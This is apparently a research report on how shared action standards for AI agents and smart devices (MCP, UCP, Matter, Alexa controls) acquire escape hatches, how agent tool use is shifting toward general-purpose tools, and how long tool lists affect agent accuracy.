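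Developers don't adopt a common list of actions just because their tools do similar things. Web search is nearly the same operation everywhere, yet the web search tools in Microsoft's survey had many different names. MCP accepted all of them, so developers had no reason to agree on one. OpenAI gave developers a reason to follow a standard, because a server without the required pair of tools could not connect to ChatGPT in the ordinary way. When OpenAI dropped that requirement, developers could design their own tools again, unless they wanted to support deep research or company knowledge.

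A powerful platform can therefore get its vocabulary adopted, but several such platforms can each introduce their own. Forrester reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and that Google's Gemini app had 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Either audience is large enough to make merchants take the company's protocol seriously. However, Amazon chose to borrow UCP, so a powerful platform doesn't always add another vocabulary, and Matter shows that rivals of this size can agree on one list from the start.

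Actions also need stable meanings, and those in shopping are only partly stable. UCP had at least four dated versions between January and August 2026, and Salesforce's *Configuration and Discovery* shows its shop software supporting more than one at once. A new version doesn't necessarily change what completing a checkout means, but an agent and a shop must share a version to work together. UCP lets each business decide when to retire old versions. Much of the variation between shops is in optional parts for delivery, discounts, loyalty schemes and split payments, which can change while the basic steps stay the same.

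These conditions explain why a common list forms, but they explain less about whether anyone uses it. ACP had similar providers, a powerful platform and a short list of clear actions, and Instant Checkout still failed. One possible reason is that merchants give up more than lamp makers do. A lamp maker loses little when another company's app dims its lamp, but a shop can use its checkout to offer extras and build a relationship with the customer. OpenAI's remark about flexibility is consistent with this. TechRound reports a simpler explanation, that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not complete their purchases there. If so, a better list of actions would not have prevented the failure.

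## Why do shared action standards acquire general-purpose escape hatches?

A shared action standard covers only the actions its members have agreed on, while products keep gaining features it doesn't include. Most standards therefore have escape hatches, which let people do things the defined actions don't cover. A hatch for one named command on one lamp adds only one entry to the list of an agent's possible effects, but no one can write a complete list if a hatch forwards any message to any device.

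### How a missing feature becomes a generic control

Suppose a lamp maker designs a lamp that flickers like a candle, and the Matter standard has no command for flickering. The maker can propose one, but the proposal needs the support of two other companies, and rivals that sell no flickering lamp have little reason to hurry. The lamp is due in shops in the autumn, so the maker adds a private command and supports it in its own app.

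This is enough for customers who use that app, but not for a smart-home hub or an agent. Suppose twenty makers each have three such features and there are five controllers. Supporting every feature in every controller takes 20 × 3 × 5 = 300 pieces of work. If the controllers instead share one generic control, roughly "set the feature called X to the value Y", the makers describe 60 features and each controller implements the control once, for a total of 65. A common vocabulary was justified by the same kind of saving, but the generic control bypasses that vocabulary.

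Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, went through something like this in 2018. Device makers could use Amazon's standard commands for common functions, but an unusual feature needed a second add-on, which customers had to enable separately. Amazon's *New Alexa Smart Home Flexible Building Block APIs* (2018) let makers combine standard commands and custom features in one add-on. It also introduced three generic controls as "building blocks" for a device's full set of features. Three months later, Amazon's *New Alexa Smart Home Developer Tools Enable Seamless Voice Control* (2018) made the controls generally available in the United States.

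*Matter Brand Experience (MBX)*, a proposal on a developer's personal page, calls for a similar step for Matter. According to the proposal, the Apple, Google and Amazon apps cannot display private features, so makers keep building their own apps. Under MBX, each maker would write one interface program of about 100 lines, and every platform's app would run it. One developer's page is weak evidence of demand, but the same complaint led to Alexa's generic controls.

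Escape hatches differ in how much they widen an agent's action space:

| Escape hatch | What the standard fixes | What each maker decides | What permission to use it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private addition | How to number and send a command | The command and its effect | One more action for each command |
| Generic control | The operation, such as choosing a mode or flipping a switch | Which feature the control operates | Every feature that a maker connects to it |
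| Raw pass-through | How a message reaches the device | The meaning of the whole message | Anything the device's software accepts |

### Private commands in Matter

Matter gives each maker a range of numbers for its own clusters. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Creating manufacturer-specific clusters in Matter application*, a private cluster's identifier has 32 bits. The first half is the maker's vendor number, so two makers cannot use the same identifier by accident. The second half must lie between 0xFC00 and 0xFFFE, which leaves room for 1,023 private clusters per vendor number. For example, 0xFFF1FC01 is cluster 0xFC01 from vendor 0xFFF1, a number reserved for testing.

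A device maker can also add private attributes, commands and events to a standard cluster. Nordic Semiconductor's example adds a command to Basic Information, the cluster that describes the device. Someone who lets an agent use a whole standard cluster may therefore also be allowing private commands.

The maker writes each addition into a definition file, with names, numbers and types of input. The file can be as exact as the standard's own definitions, but a controller does not get it from the device. A controller can read a list of the commands that a cluster accepts, but the list contains only numbers. A controller that finds command 0 in cluster 0xFFF1FC01 cannot tell whether the command makes the lamp flicker or erases its settings.

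To use the command, an app developer needs the maker's definition file. Google's *Manufacturer-specific traits on Android* explains how to generate code for the app by running the file through a generator. The app can then address the private cluster just as it would a standard one. A developer could presumably use the same file to build an agent tool with a proper name and defined inputs.

A household that buys one flickering lamp then has one more action to review. Matter's certification does not cover that action, so the household has less assurance about it than about `MoveToLevel`.

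Private clusters can also widen general tools that are narrow only because the vocabulary is closed, such as SimuHome's `execute_command`. In a real home, a tool that accepts any cluster and command number could also send every private command, so what it can do would depend on what the household buys. Private clusters are at least easy to recognise, since standard ones have short numbers such as 0x0008.

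### One control for many features

The Connectivity Standards Alliance describes all of Matter's application clusters as "generic interfaces", but Mode Select is far more generic than the rest. A device with this cluster publishes a list of modes, each with a number and a label written by the maker. A coffee machine might offer "Espresso", "Lungo" and "Descale". The controller selects a mode by sending its number in the `ChangeToMode` command.

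The agent can choose only from the published list, so the control is well defined for any one machine. But the standard does not fix what the modes do, so `ChangeToMode` with the number 3 might make a coffee on one machine and start a half-hour cleaning cycle on another. Makers can attach standard tags that indicate a mode's meaning, but the tags are optional.

Alexa has a control for modes too, and two more for numbers and switches. Amazon's *Generic controllers* shows how makers can use them several times on one device:

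- `ModeController` sets one of a list of values. A washing machine can have one instance called `Washer.WashCycle` and another called `Washer.WashTemperature`.
- `RangeController` sets a number. A ceiling fan can have `Fan.Speed` and `Fan.Light`.
- `ToggleController` turns something on or off. A stove can have `Oven.Light` and `Stovetop.ResidualHeat`, a safety feature that warns people when the cooktop is too hot to touch.

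A rule that lets an agent use any toggle would cover both of the stove's toggles, so the agent could switch off the heat warning if the maker allows people to do so. Amazon also lists its specific lock control as a counterpart of both the generic toggle and the generic mode control, so a maker could apparently present a lock as an ordinary switch.

These controls differ very little from narrow ones technically. Amazon's *Alexa.ToggleController 3.0* describes `PowerController`, the standard command for switching a device on or off, as a "pre-built, named instance" of the generic toggle. The operation is the same, but Amazon has fixed what it applies to. When device makers choose the name, a household can still permit only `Oven.Light`, but it has to check what the next brand calls its oven light, which is the same work as matching up the tools of two calendar servers.

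Amazon advises device makers to choose the most specific control available, because people have to say a generic control's name when they speak to Alexa, whereas specific controls allow more natural phrases. But a device can have only one instance of each specific control, so makers of more complicated appliances have a reason to use generic ones.

Amazon has restored some shared meaning by letting makers connect a few fixed phrases to a generic control. For example, "open" can raise the lid of a smart bin. Each phrase can be used only once within an add-on, so if the same add-on also covers the maker's bread bin, only one of the two controls can have "open".

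### Passing a raw message through

Unix, the operating system on which Linux is modelled, lets programs read, write and search through most devices as if they were files. GNU's *Generic I/O Control operations* explains that most devices also have a few "peculiar operations" that do not fit this model, such as rewinding a tape or ejecting a disc. It says that creating separate functions for all of them would be impractical, so programs use a single function called `ioctl` instead.

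A program gives `ioctl` an open device, a code number for the operation and the address of some data. The driver, the software that runs the device, determines what the code means and how to interpret the data. Linux man-pages' *ioctl(2)* calls the function a "catch-all" and names no standard that governs it. The 2013 edition of POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, covers `ioctl`, but its text, reproduced in Debian's *ioctl.3p*, leaves the function's effects "unspecified" for every device outside one family.

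Linux developers later tried to make the code numbers more informative. They divided the 32 bits into two for the direction in which data travels, 14 for the size of the data, eight for a group of operations and eight for a serial number. A program could in principle use these to check a call before making it, but the sizes are often wrong, because of faulty code and old numbers that nobody could change. Too many drivers already depended on the old numbers by the time the developers added the new structure. According to the manual, the structure "does not help in checking".

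Tuya, a company whose components many smart-home brands build into their products, uses a similar method on Zigbee, an older wireless standard from which Matter took the idea of clusters. Many Tuya devices handle nearly everything through one private cluster, number 0xEF00. A message contains the number of a "data point", the type of value and the value. Data point 2 can be the brightness on a dimmer and the target temperature on a radiator valve. Volunteers who write software for Zigbee hubs keep tables of what these numbers mean on each model.

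Tuya's cluster is private, like the flickering lamp's, but one command in it carries almost every function of the device. The same could happen in Matter, because its numbering scheme does not stop a maker from defining a single private command that accepts any string of data. A reviewer can see from the identifier who defined a command, but not how much the command can do.

Neither method gives a program unlimited power over a particular device. A driver normally rejects codes it does not recognise, and a radiator valve cannot unlock a door, whatever message it receives. Somebody could list the effects of one driver or valve by studying it, but they could not get that list from the standard and would have to repeat the study for the next model.

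### Does a widely shared layer have to be general?

The internet and Unix are both widely shared and very general, which suggests that one property might require the other. *On the Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2016) gives a more exact account. Such systems are commonly pictured as an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many implementations at the bottom and one common layer at the narrow waist. Applications can reach the implementations only through that layer.

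Beck compares possible common layers by logical strength. A specification S₁ is weaker than S₂ if everything that S₁ guarantees follows from S₂. He then defines two sets:

- pre(S) contains everything on which an acceptable program could implement S. These are its possible implementations.
- post(S) contains everything that an acceptable program could build on S. These are its possible applications.

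If layer S₁ is weaker than layer S₂, anything that can implement S₂ can also implement S₁, so pre(S₁) ⊇ pre(S₂). S₂ can also support every application that S₁ can, so post(S₁) ⊆ post(S₂).

For example, a weak specification for lamps might require only that they switch on and off, while a strong one also requires that they dim. Lamps that can do both meet either specification, but those that cannot dim meet only the weak one. Applications that only switch lamps work under both specifications, but an alarm that slowly brightens the room before dawn needs the strong one.

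*Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) points out that the theorem is about what people could build, not what they have built. The theorem also gives only the direction of any change in the two sets, and a change in strength can leave either set unchanged.

Because a weaker layer may lose applications, Beck has designers first choose the necessary applications and then look for the weakest layer that supports them all. He calls the choice of applications the most consequential one in the design. Community members have a strong incentive to get their own applications included, because anyone whose application is left out may have to use services outside the common layer. The maker of the flickering lamp is in this position.

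Beck treats weakness and generality as separate properties. The internet and Unix support far more applications than their designers had in mind, and weakness cannot explain this because it tends to reduce the number of applications. Beck believes they support so many because both offer a small set of operations that don't overlap and that people can combine freely.

His example from Unix is creating a process, which means starting another running program. Earlier systems often reserved this for privileged code, but Unix let ordinary programs do it through a simple operation called `fork`. Because the operation was so general, people could write their own command-line interpreters, and programs could also overwhelm a machine by starting too many processes.

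Under the model, therefore, a widely shared layer does not have to be general. Matter's On/Off cluster is weak enough for almost any appliance to implement, yet an agent can do very little with it. But few applications can work with On/Off alone, and everyone who wants to support another application has a reason to ask for more capabilities.

The theorem also implies that banning escape hatches reduces the number of products that can meet a standard. If Matter added a rule that devices must accept only the standard commands, the new specification would be stronger, because it would guarantee everything the old one did and also rule out other commands. Every lamp with a private flicker command would no longer comply, but households could rely on the published list being complete. An interface that is narrow in the sense that matters for agents is therefore a strong specification, because it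 guarantees the absence of other effects.

At the other extreme, a raw pass-through guarantees only that a message arrives. Nearly any device can implement that, which helps explain why pass-throughs are so easy to adopt. But to build a thermostat app, a developer also needs the maker's private list of codes, so the useful part of the agreement is still not shared.

The internet's common layer is itself a kind of pass-through, since it delivers data regardless of what the data means. This is reasonable because a network only has to forward the data. A lock acts on what it receives, so the internet's success is a poor argument for giving locks an equally open interface.

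People sometimes accept a common layer that supports fewer uses. Home routers usually let many devices share one internet address, so a computer elsewhere cannot ordinarily start a connection to one of them. This rules out some applications in which home computers contact each other directly. Most households never needed those applications, and the people who did found workarounds. The routers became ubiquitous.

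Beck's model leaves out cost, competition and the order in which companies join, and he presents his wider claims about adoption as a tradeoff rather than a fixed rule. Systems Approach's *Narrow Waists and Big Ideas* uses the same history to argue that anyone who needs universal agreement should start with the smallest and least controversial part. The internet's designers solved one problem, how to address and route data worldwide, and left reliable delivery, security and much else to others.

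### When specific actions replace a hatch

Standards can also become more specific as they grow. Matter 1.2, released in October 2023, added dishwashers, washing machines and robot vacuum cleaners, and gave each its own mode cluster. Makers still write the mode labels, but the dishwasher cluster defines tags such as Normal, Heavy and Light. Every dishwasher must have at least one mode tagged Normal, so a controller can look for that tag on any brand. Separate clusters also mean that an agent with permission to change dishwasher modes can't change the coffee machine's modes, which it could do if both appliances used Mode Select.

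The later clusters only partly replace Mode Select, which remains available for products without a cluster of their own. Makers can also still offer modes that the standard tags describe only roughly, but each later cluster limits that flexibility to one kind of appliance.

Newer versions have continued in this direction. *Matter 1.5.1*, a list kept by the independent software project Matterbridge, includes separate clusters for door chimes, closures and energy metering. The chime cluster is already in its second revision, which lets a controller ask for a particular sound.

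Adding a specific action does not close an escape hatch that existing software depends on, as the history of Unix also shows. Programs once used `ioctl` for terminal settings, and there are now dedicated functions for them. On Linux, those functions still call `ioctl` underneath, so a program can still call it directly.

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records from the organisation HL7, controls its escape hatch more tightly. Hospitals record far more than any common format could include, so FHIR allows anyone to define an extension. Each extension carries a web address that identifies its definition and a value of a standard type. Software can ignore an ordinary extension it does not recognise. If an extension changes the meaning of the information around it, for example by marking a statement as untrue, its author must label it as a modifier. Software that does not recognise a modifier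 must not process that information as if the modifier were absent.

Under these rules, most extensions resemble the private additions in Matter, but other people can look up what they mean. The rules suit records better than devices, because a hospital's software can safely skip an unknown note about a patient's preferred language, while a controller that skips an unknown command fails to do what the user asked.

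### A narrow addition: erasing a device

A private command can also be a trial version of a standard one. *Enabling Research Extensions in Matter via Custom Clusters*, which Mangar, Chandler and colleagues presented at a security workshop in February 2026, works through an example. People who sell or recycle a smart device may leave network passwords or health information on it, and Matter has no command for erasing all such data. The researchers added a cluster called `Sanitize` to a simulated microwave oven. The cluster's only command, `SanitizeDevice`, takes no inputs, requires a fairly high level of access and returns success or failure.

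This adds exactly one action to the vocabulary. The action is destructive, so a household may well decide that no agent should have it, but it needs to read only one line to decide. A generic toggle or a raw message could have erased the same data without giving the household a clear line to read.

The oven still worked with controllers that did not support the new cluster. To make the command available in Home Assistant, the researchers had to register the cluster in its Matter software and write an add-on with a button. The add-on calls a general function that takes a device, a cluster number and a command number. An agent limited to the button would have a narrow interface. Letting it call the function directly would give it an interface much closer to SimuHome's `execute_command` with private commands included.

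Mangar and colleagues wrote the cluster as a template for other researchers, not as a submission to the Alliance, so it isn't evidence that makers want a standard erasure command. The template lets the programmer decide which data counts as sensitive, so one oven might erase its passwords but keep a record of when its owners cook. The published code also reports success after scheduling the erasure but before finishing it. For a standard command, makers would have to agree on what data a device must erase and when it may report success, and a certification test would have to check both.

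Amazon's generic controls include one for retrieving and deleting customer data, so at least one large platform already has a shared action of this general kind.

### Are hatches inevitable?

Private additions are almost inevitable in a standard for products. A maker controls the software in its own lamp, and the Alliance cannot stop it from adding a command. The Alliance can withhold certification from the command, as it does now, or from the whole lamp. Withholding it from the whole lamp would give households a complete list of actions, but it would also exclude products from makers who want to offer something new, who are often the makers a young standard most needs.

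Generic controls are more of a choice. They suit a platform owner that wants to cover every device before anyone has agreed on the actions, as Amazon did in 2018. Matter's later mode clusters show that a standards body can narrow such a control once enough makers sell the same kind of appliance. This takes continued work, which may never be worthwhile for rare products.

Raw pass-through is the easiest escape hatch to avoid in a new standard. GNU's argument that nobody could write a function for every odd operation is fair for an operating system that must support any hardware, but weaker for a standard that gives each maker room for more than a thousand clusters of its own. A company in Tuya's position could give each function its own private command, with a name and a type, and publish the definitions. This would take more effort than one command that carries everything, but far less than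 persuading two rivals to adopt each function.

A standard without an escape hatch could still succeed if makers had somewhere else to put their extra features, as makers of Matter devices do with their own apps. If the standard had to be the only way to control a product, a closed list of actions would probably fail in any field where products change quickly. OpenAI's `search` and `fetch` worked as a closed pair for document collections, but became an obstacle when OpenAI required them of servers that did other things. These few cases differ in many ways besides their escape hatches, so they can't establish how much banning hatches would reduce adoption.

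If a household's agent may only dim lights and lock doors, the hall lamp's candle effect can stay in the maker's app, which the agent can't access. A resident can then switch the effect on by hand.

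## Are agents in practice moving from specific tools to general ones?

Developers increasingly download browsers, command lines and other general-purpose tools for their agents, but the mix of tools they publish has hardly changed. Both findings come from Stein's March 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute, which covers public MCP servers from November 2024 to February 2026. The shift in downloads is modest, and because it concerns which servers people install, it can't show whether any shared standard has become broader.

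### How Stein counted

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and added entries from the Smithery registry, which gave 73,338 candidates. Stein then dropped duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read the remaining descriptions and remove anything that was not a server with clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

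Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, the main public registries of JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 of the servers, with a total of 42,498 tools, had these counts.

The model labelled each tool by whether it reads data, reasons about data or acts, which means changing something outside the agent. The narrow or general label applied to each server as a whole. Web scraping and unrestricted file access counted as general, as did browser and computer control. The two labels are independent, so a tool that searches the whole internet is general but only reads.

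### Downloads moved and publishing did not

| Measure | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose servers, share of downloads | 41% | 50% |
| General-purpose servers, share of published servers | about 21% | about 21% |
| Tools that act, share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| Tools that act, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% | 71% |

Developers were no more likely to publish general servers at the end of the period than at the start, but people who installed servers chose general ones more often. Over the whole period, general servers accounted for 14.3% of published tools and 45.4% of downloads.

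Downloads of narrow servers also grew, though somewhat more slowly than those of general servers. Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If general servers had roughly 41% of downloads at the start, their monthly downloads grew about 210-fold and those of narrow servers about 150-fold.

Stein also fitted a curve to general tools' share of downloads. The curve levels off at 55%, but the 95% confidence interval for that ceiling runs from 50% to 100%, so the fit is consistent both with no further rise and with general tools eventually accounting for all downloads.

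The growth in tools that act was much larger. At first it came from tools for particular programs and services, and later mostly from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for web browsing.

About 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that act, while 95% of downloaded reading tools were narrow. Together with the overall shares, these figures imply that about two thirds of the downloads of acting tools were for general ones. Agents therefore tend to look things up with tools made for one source, but those that make changes more often have tools that could change almost anything.

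Narrow tools for taking actions also became more common. The number of public servers with payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most people would probably want a payment tool to be narrow, and many developers evidently still build such tools.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The narrow and general labels matter most here and are the least reliable. Stein's experts agreed with the model on 72% of servers, but about 79% of the published servers are labelled narrow, so a person who called every server narrow without reading anything would agree with the model about 79% of the time. Kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.3 for the narrow and general labels and 0.7 for the labels for reading, reasoning and acting, so the evidence for the trend towards action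 is more reliable.

Random labelling errors would not normally create a trend. They make a real change look smaller, because some general servers are counted as narrow and some narrow ones as general. A wrong label on one very popular server would be more serious, because a nine-point increase in that server's share of downloads could produce the entire rise.

This worry is reasonable, because attention to MCP servers is concentrated. O'Reilly (2025) analyzed 2,874 servers and found that the top ten held 45.7% of their combined GitHub stars. Two of those ten, Browser Use and Playwright, control web browsers. Their popularity also gives some support to Stein's trend, since a browser is clearly a general-purpose tool.

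Labelling whole servers can make a raw database query count as narrow, and it can also make a narrow tool count as general. For example, Desktop Commander's tool for stopping a running program counts as general because the same server can run any command on a computer. Stein's instructions to the model also included a worked example in which a server with almost no documentation counted as general. Presumably few people install such servers, so this would affect the published share more than the download share.

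Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each day, while another who leaves a server running for a year adds one. To measure the trend in tools that act, Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server has three reading tools and one that acts, each installation adds three reading downloads and one acting download, even if the agent only uses the one that acts. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

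The steady 21% share of published servers is also weak evidence of what working agents can reach, because many published servers don't work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 servers chosen at random from a registry of 24,135. Only 48.8% answered the protocol's opening message, and 37.5% never started.

### Larger collections since February

Several teams have since gathered more tools than Stein did. None has published a split between narrow and general tools, so Stein's figures for February 2026 appear to be the latest.

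*Automation's Early Footprint* (September 2026) describes 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings, which the AI company Cohere collected from seven public directories in May. That is nearly four times Stein's total, but much of the difference may come from the wider search, so the difference does not measure growth.

Cohere asked whether each tool could carry out a whole task from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and only 2.6% could. It sorted the remaining tools into 1,136 categories of work. Of these, 693 covered pieces of work smaller than an O\*NET task, and another 411 spanned several O\*NET tasks. Most categories of published tools therefore cover quite specific work.

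However, a tool for a small task can still be broad. Running one command is a smaller job than maintaining a computer network, but a tool that runs any command can do far more harm than the size of the job suggests. Cohere also found over a thousand tools that matched the task "Use computer software to generate new images", which it describes as broad enough to cover many general-purpose tools. Such a tool may serve many purposes even though its only effect is to produce a picture. Cohere's categories therefore can't be used to count narrow interfaces.

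In October, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reported a still larger collection, with 1,328,233 tools from 17 marketplaces. Tang and colleagues extracted the tools from source code instead of project descriptions, and grouped those they could classify under 58,915 capabilities. Software development made up 15% of the classified tools, compared with 67% for software and IT in Stein's study. The gap probably reflects different categories more than a change in the tools, because Tang and colleagues count infrastructure, data and the web separately.

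Their method could help measure generality better because it classifies individual tools. For example, `execute_sql`, `run_sql` and `execute_query` belong to one capability if each runs whatever database query the user supplies. A researcher could label each of the 58,915 capabilities as narrow or general and apply that label to every tool in the group. Some tools would still be mislabeled, since an evaluation found 87% of sampled tools in the right group. Measuring use would also require download or call counts.

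*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) examined 33,319 MCP-related GitHub projects collected in June 2026. Nearly half belonged to a second wave of growth that peaked in March. Projects that apply the protocol had continued to spread into niches such as email access, trading and biomedical research. This spread fits Stein's finding that the supply of tools has stayed mostly narrow, although a server built for one product can still include a tool with very broad powers.

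### Calls that downloads miss

When a company hosts an MCP server on its own machines, users connect to it without downloading anything. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, runs such a server and reports more than a million monthly users and over five million tool calls every working day. Nearly a third of the calls write data, for instance by creating a work item or changing its status.

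At that rate, Atlassian's server handles roughly 100 million calls a month. These can't be compared directly with Stein's 14 million downloads, because one installation can lead to thousands of calls or none. But they show that a great deal of activity isn't captured in the download data. The server would probably count as narrow under Stein's scheme, because it gives access to one company's platform. Atlassian also says that 44% of its MCP users are not on software teams, whereas 90% of the downloads in Stein's data were of servers for software and IT work.

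Other operators report similar growth. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. Resend, an email service, passed a million calls in a month. Railway, a software host, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500% between July and August. It also reported that deploying software and reading logs were among the most common calls.

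All these figures come from organisations with something to promote. Atlassian is advertising its own server, and the foundation oversees MCP. Neither reports how many calls failed or repeated an earlier attempt at the same job. The ChatGPT figure has no published starting point, so the total could still be small after a 98-fold rise. The reports are good evidence that people use specific tools heavily, but they can't show whether specific tools are gaining on general ones, because no operator counts what its users' agents do elsewhere in a browser.

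Download counts also miss general tools that come built into a product. A coding agent usually has its own command line, so users don't have to install one through MCP. *SWE-chat* (2026) recorded 1,996,558 tool calls by coding agents working for real users, and only 1.4% went to MCP servers that the users had installed. In the sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, running commands was the most common kind of call for both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, ahead of reading and editing files. Stein's 50% may therefore understate how much coding agents rely on general tools. It also leaves out the specific tools that office workers reach through hosted servers, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

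### What could have caused the shift

A rise in the general share of downloads can come about in two ways. Let *w* be a server's share of downloads, and let *g* be 1 if the server is general and 0 if it is narrow. The general share is the sum of *w* × *g* over all servers, and between an old and a new date it changes by

**Σ (w_new − w_old) × g_old + Σ w_new × (g_new − g_old)**

The first sum measures the effect of people switching between servers, for example from a calendar server to a browser, and the second measures the effect of servers becoming broader, such as a calendar server gaining a tool for running any script.

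Stein read each server's description once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones, and gave each server one label for the whole period. The data can therefore only contain the first kind of change, and the second sum is zero by construction. Some servers may well have widened, but the rise from 41% to 50% is not evidence that they did.

The rise is even weaker evidence about shared vocabularies. MCP is a format for describing tools and has no standard actions that could broaden. Every server in the study uses MCP, so the study has no comparison group without it.

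Several other causes would fit the same figures. Better models may have made browsers and computer control more useful. O'Reilly suggests that many services have no usable programming interface or restrict access to it, which makes a browser the simplest and sometimes the only way in. If so, agents use general tools where specific ones are missing, and more shared actions would reduce the demand for browsers. The sample may also include many programmers who need a browser only so that an agent can test a website they are building.

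Standardisation could still have contributed. A Stripe server gives every agent product that supports MCP access to one service, while a browser server takes the same work to connect and gives access to nearly every website. A common format may therefore benefit general tools more than narrow ones. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how often agents chose a general tool for similar users with and without MCP, on the same models and tasks. A company that introduces MCP support to some customers before others could make that comparison.

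Liu and colleagues come closest to answering a separate question, whether existing tool sets widen. Across successive versions of the 515 servers they traced, the average number of tools, the number of inputs and the length of descriptions all grew. But a tool set can grow without becoming broader. In one of their simulated changes, a weather tool gains an input for the number of days to forecast, which gives an agent no new power over anything. They also group stricter and looser limits on inputs in one category, so their categories don't show whether the limits tightened or loosened.

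Researchers could learn more from the same version histories by listing the possible effects of every tool in every version and counting loosened limits separately from tightened ones. To learn whether sharing makes the difference, they would need to do the same for a shared action vocabulary, such as Matter's or UCP's, and compare it with tool sets of similar age that individual companies designed for themselves. Matter's separate mode clusters for dishwashers and washing machines would count as narrowing, and a new command that accepts any string of data would count as widening. Researchers should also weight each change by how often agents use the action, because otherwise a broad command that no agent calls would count as much as one that agents call every day.

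## Do agents work better with many specific tools or a few general ones?

People may be installing more general tools because agents do better work with them. Experiments that compare the two kinds of tool seem to conflict. In one, agents with thousands of specific tools beat agents with a browser, while in another, agents with a single command line beat agents with specific tools. Both results make sense given what each agent could reach. Agents did well when they could use all of a service's API, by whatever route, and badly when the tool they needed didn't exist. But a complete list of specific tools is very long, and the model has to read it.

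### The cost of a long list

An agent product normally puts the definition of every connected tool into the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, fitted an average of 741 definitions into 120,000 tokens, or about 162 tokens each. GitHub's API description yields 1,114 tools, so at that size the full list would take

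**1,114 × 162 ≈ 180,000 tokens**

before the user has asked for anything. The models in that experiment could take in about 128,000 tokens, so the list would not have fitted. The 51 tools that Mastouri and colleagues counted on GitHub's own server would take only about 8,000.

Tool definitions vary a lot in size. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, has an API with more than 2,500 operations. Carey's *Code Mode* puts the full set of tool definitions at 1.17 million tokens, or nearly 470 per operation. Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server* gives about 244,000 tokens for a version with minimal schemas, or just under 100 per operation. At those rates, GitHub's list would take between 110,000 and 520,000 tokens. Minimal schemas save space by leaving out detail, presumably including some of the input limits that make a tool easy to check.

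Kate and colleagues also measured how long tool lists affect accuracy. They took 858 requests from an established test of tool calling and placed the right tool for each request among randomly chosen others. They varied the length of the list from 49 tools to 741, and the position of the right tool from near the start to near the end. A model passed if it wrote the correct call, but the calls were not run. The table shows each model's best and worst results on the simplest set of requests.

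| Model | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% |

Some of each drop is due to the right tool's position in the list rather than the list's length, but accuracy generally fell once the list passed about 400 tools. The models increasingly wrote badly formed calls or called the wrong function.

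Because the extra tools were random, most had nothing to do with the request. A real service has many similar tools, such as one that sends a chat message to a room and one that sends it to a person, so real lists may well cause more confusion than this experiment shows.

A list of 158 tools can also cause trouble in realistic work. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer and can also call tools for seven applications. Normally the agent saw only the tools for the application it was using. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and it used the tools less. Shuffling the normal, shorter list raised the rate to 22.7%, so incidental differences in how the tools were presented could explain part of the fall.

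### Eighteen thousand tools against a browser

In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) built a much larger catalogue of tools. They started from an existing simulation of a software company, in which language models play the staff and the agent works with programs for code, chat, planning and files. They turned almost everything these programs can do into MCP tools, including 1,085 for the code-hosting program GitLab. They then added tools for Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, which brought the total to 18,505.

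Six models attempted 175 office tasks in three ways. In the first, the agent used a browser that shows web pages as text. In the second, it could search the whole tool catalogue. In the third, researchers gave it a small set of tools they had picked by hand for the task. Half of each score came from intermediate checkpoints, and the agent got the other half only if it finished the task.

| Model | Browser | Tool search | Hand-picked tools |
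|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 ($2.20) | 52.3 ($0.85) | 54.5 ($0.66) |
| o3 | 30.5 ($1.17) | 45.4 ($0.83) | 50.6 ($0.65) |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 ($0.41) | 32.1 ($0.26) | 49.3 ($0.17) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 ($14.58) | 48.7 ($7.29) | 57.3 ($7.17) |
| Average of all six | 38.7 ($4.18) | 44.1 ($2.12) | 52.5 ($1.89) |

Hand-picked tools raised the average score by 13.79 points over the browser and saved $2.29 per task. This is an upper limit, because in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which tools a task will need. Tool search raised the average score by 5.39 points and saved $2.06 per task. Opus 4.1 accounts for almost 60% of the average saving, although every model became cheaper to run.

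The search function compares the agent's query with every tool definition and returns those closest in meaning. An agent can search again at each step, which matters because a task's wording often has little in common with the names of the tools it requires. When the researchers searched once with the task's text, the first 20 results contained only 16% of the tools they had marked as necessary. GPT-4.1, which wrote its own queries as it worked, found 45% of them while retrieving fewer than 14 tools on average.

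GPT-5 scored nearly as well with tool search as with hand-picked tools, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with tool search than with the browser. A better search engine made no meaningful difference to GPT-5-mini, which suggests that the model was a bigger limitation than the search engine.

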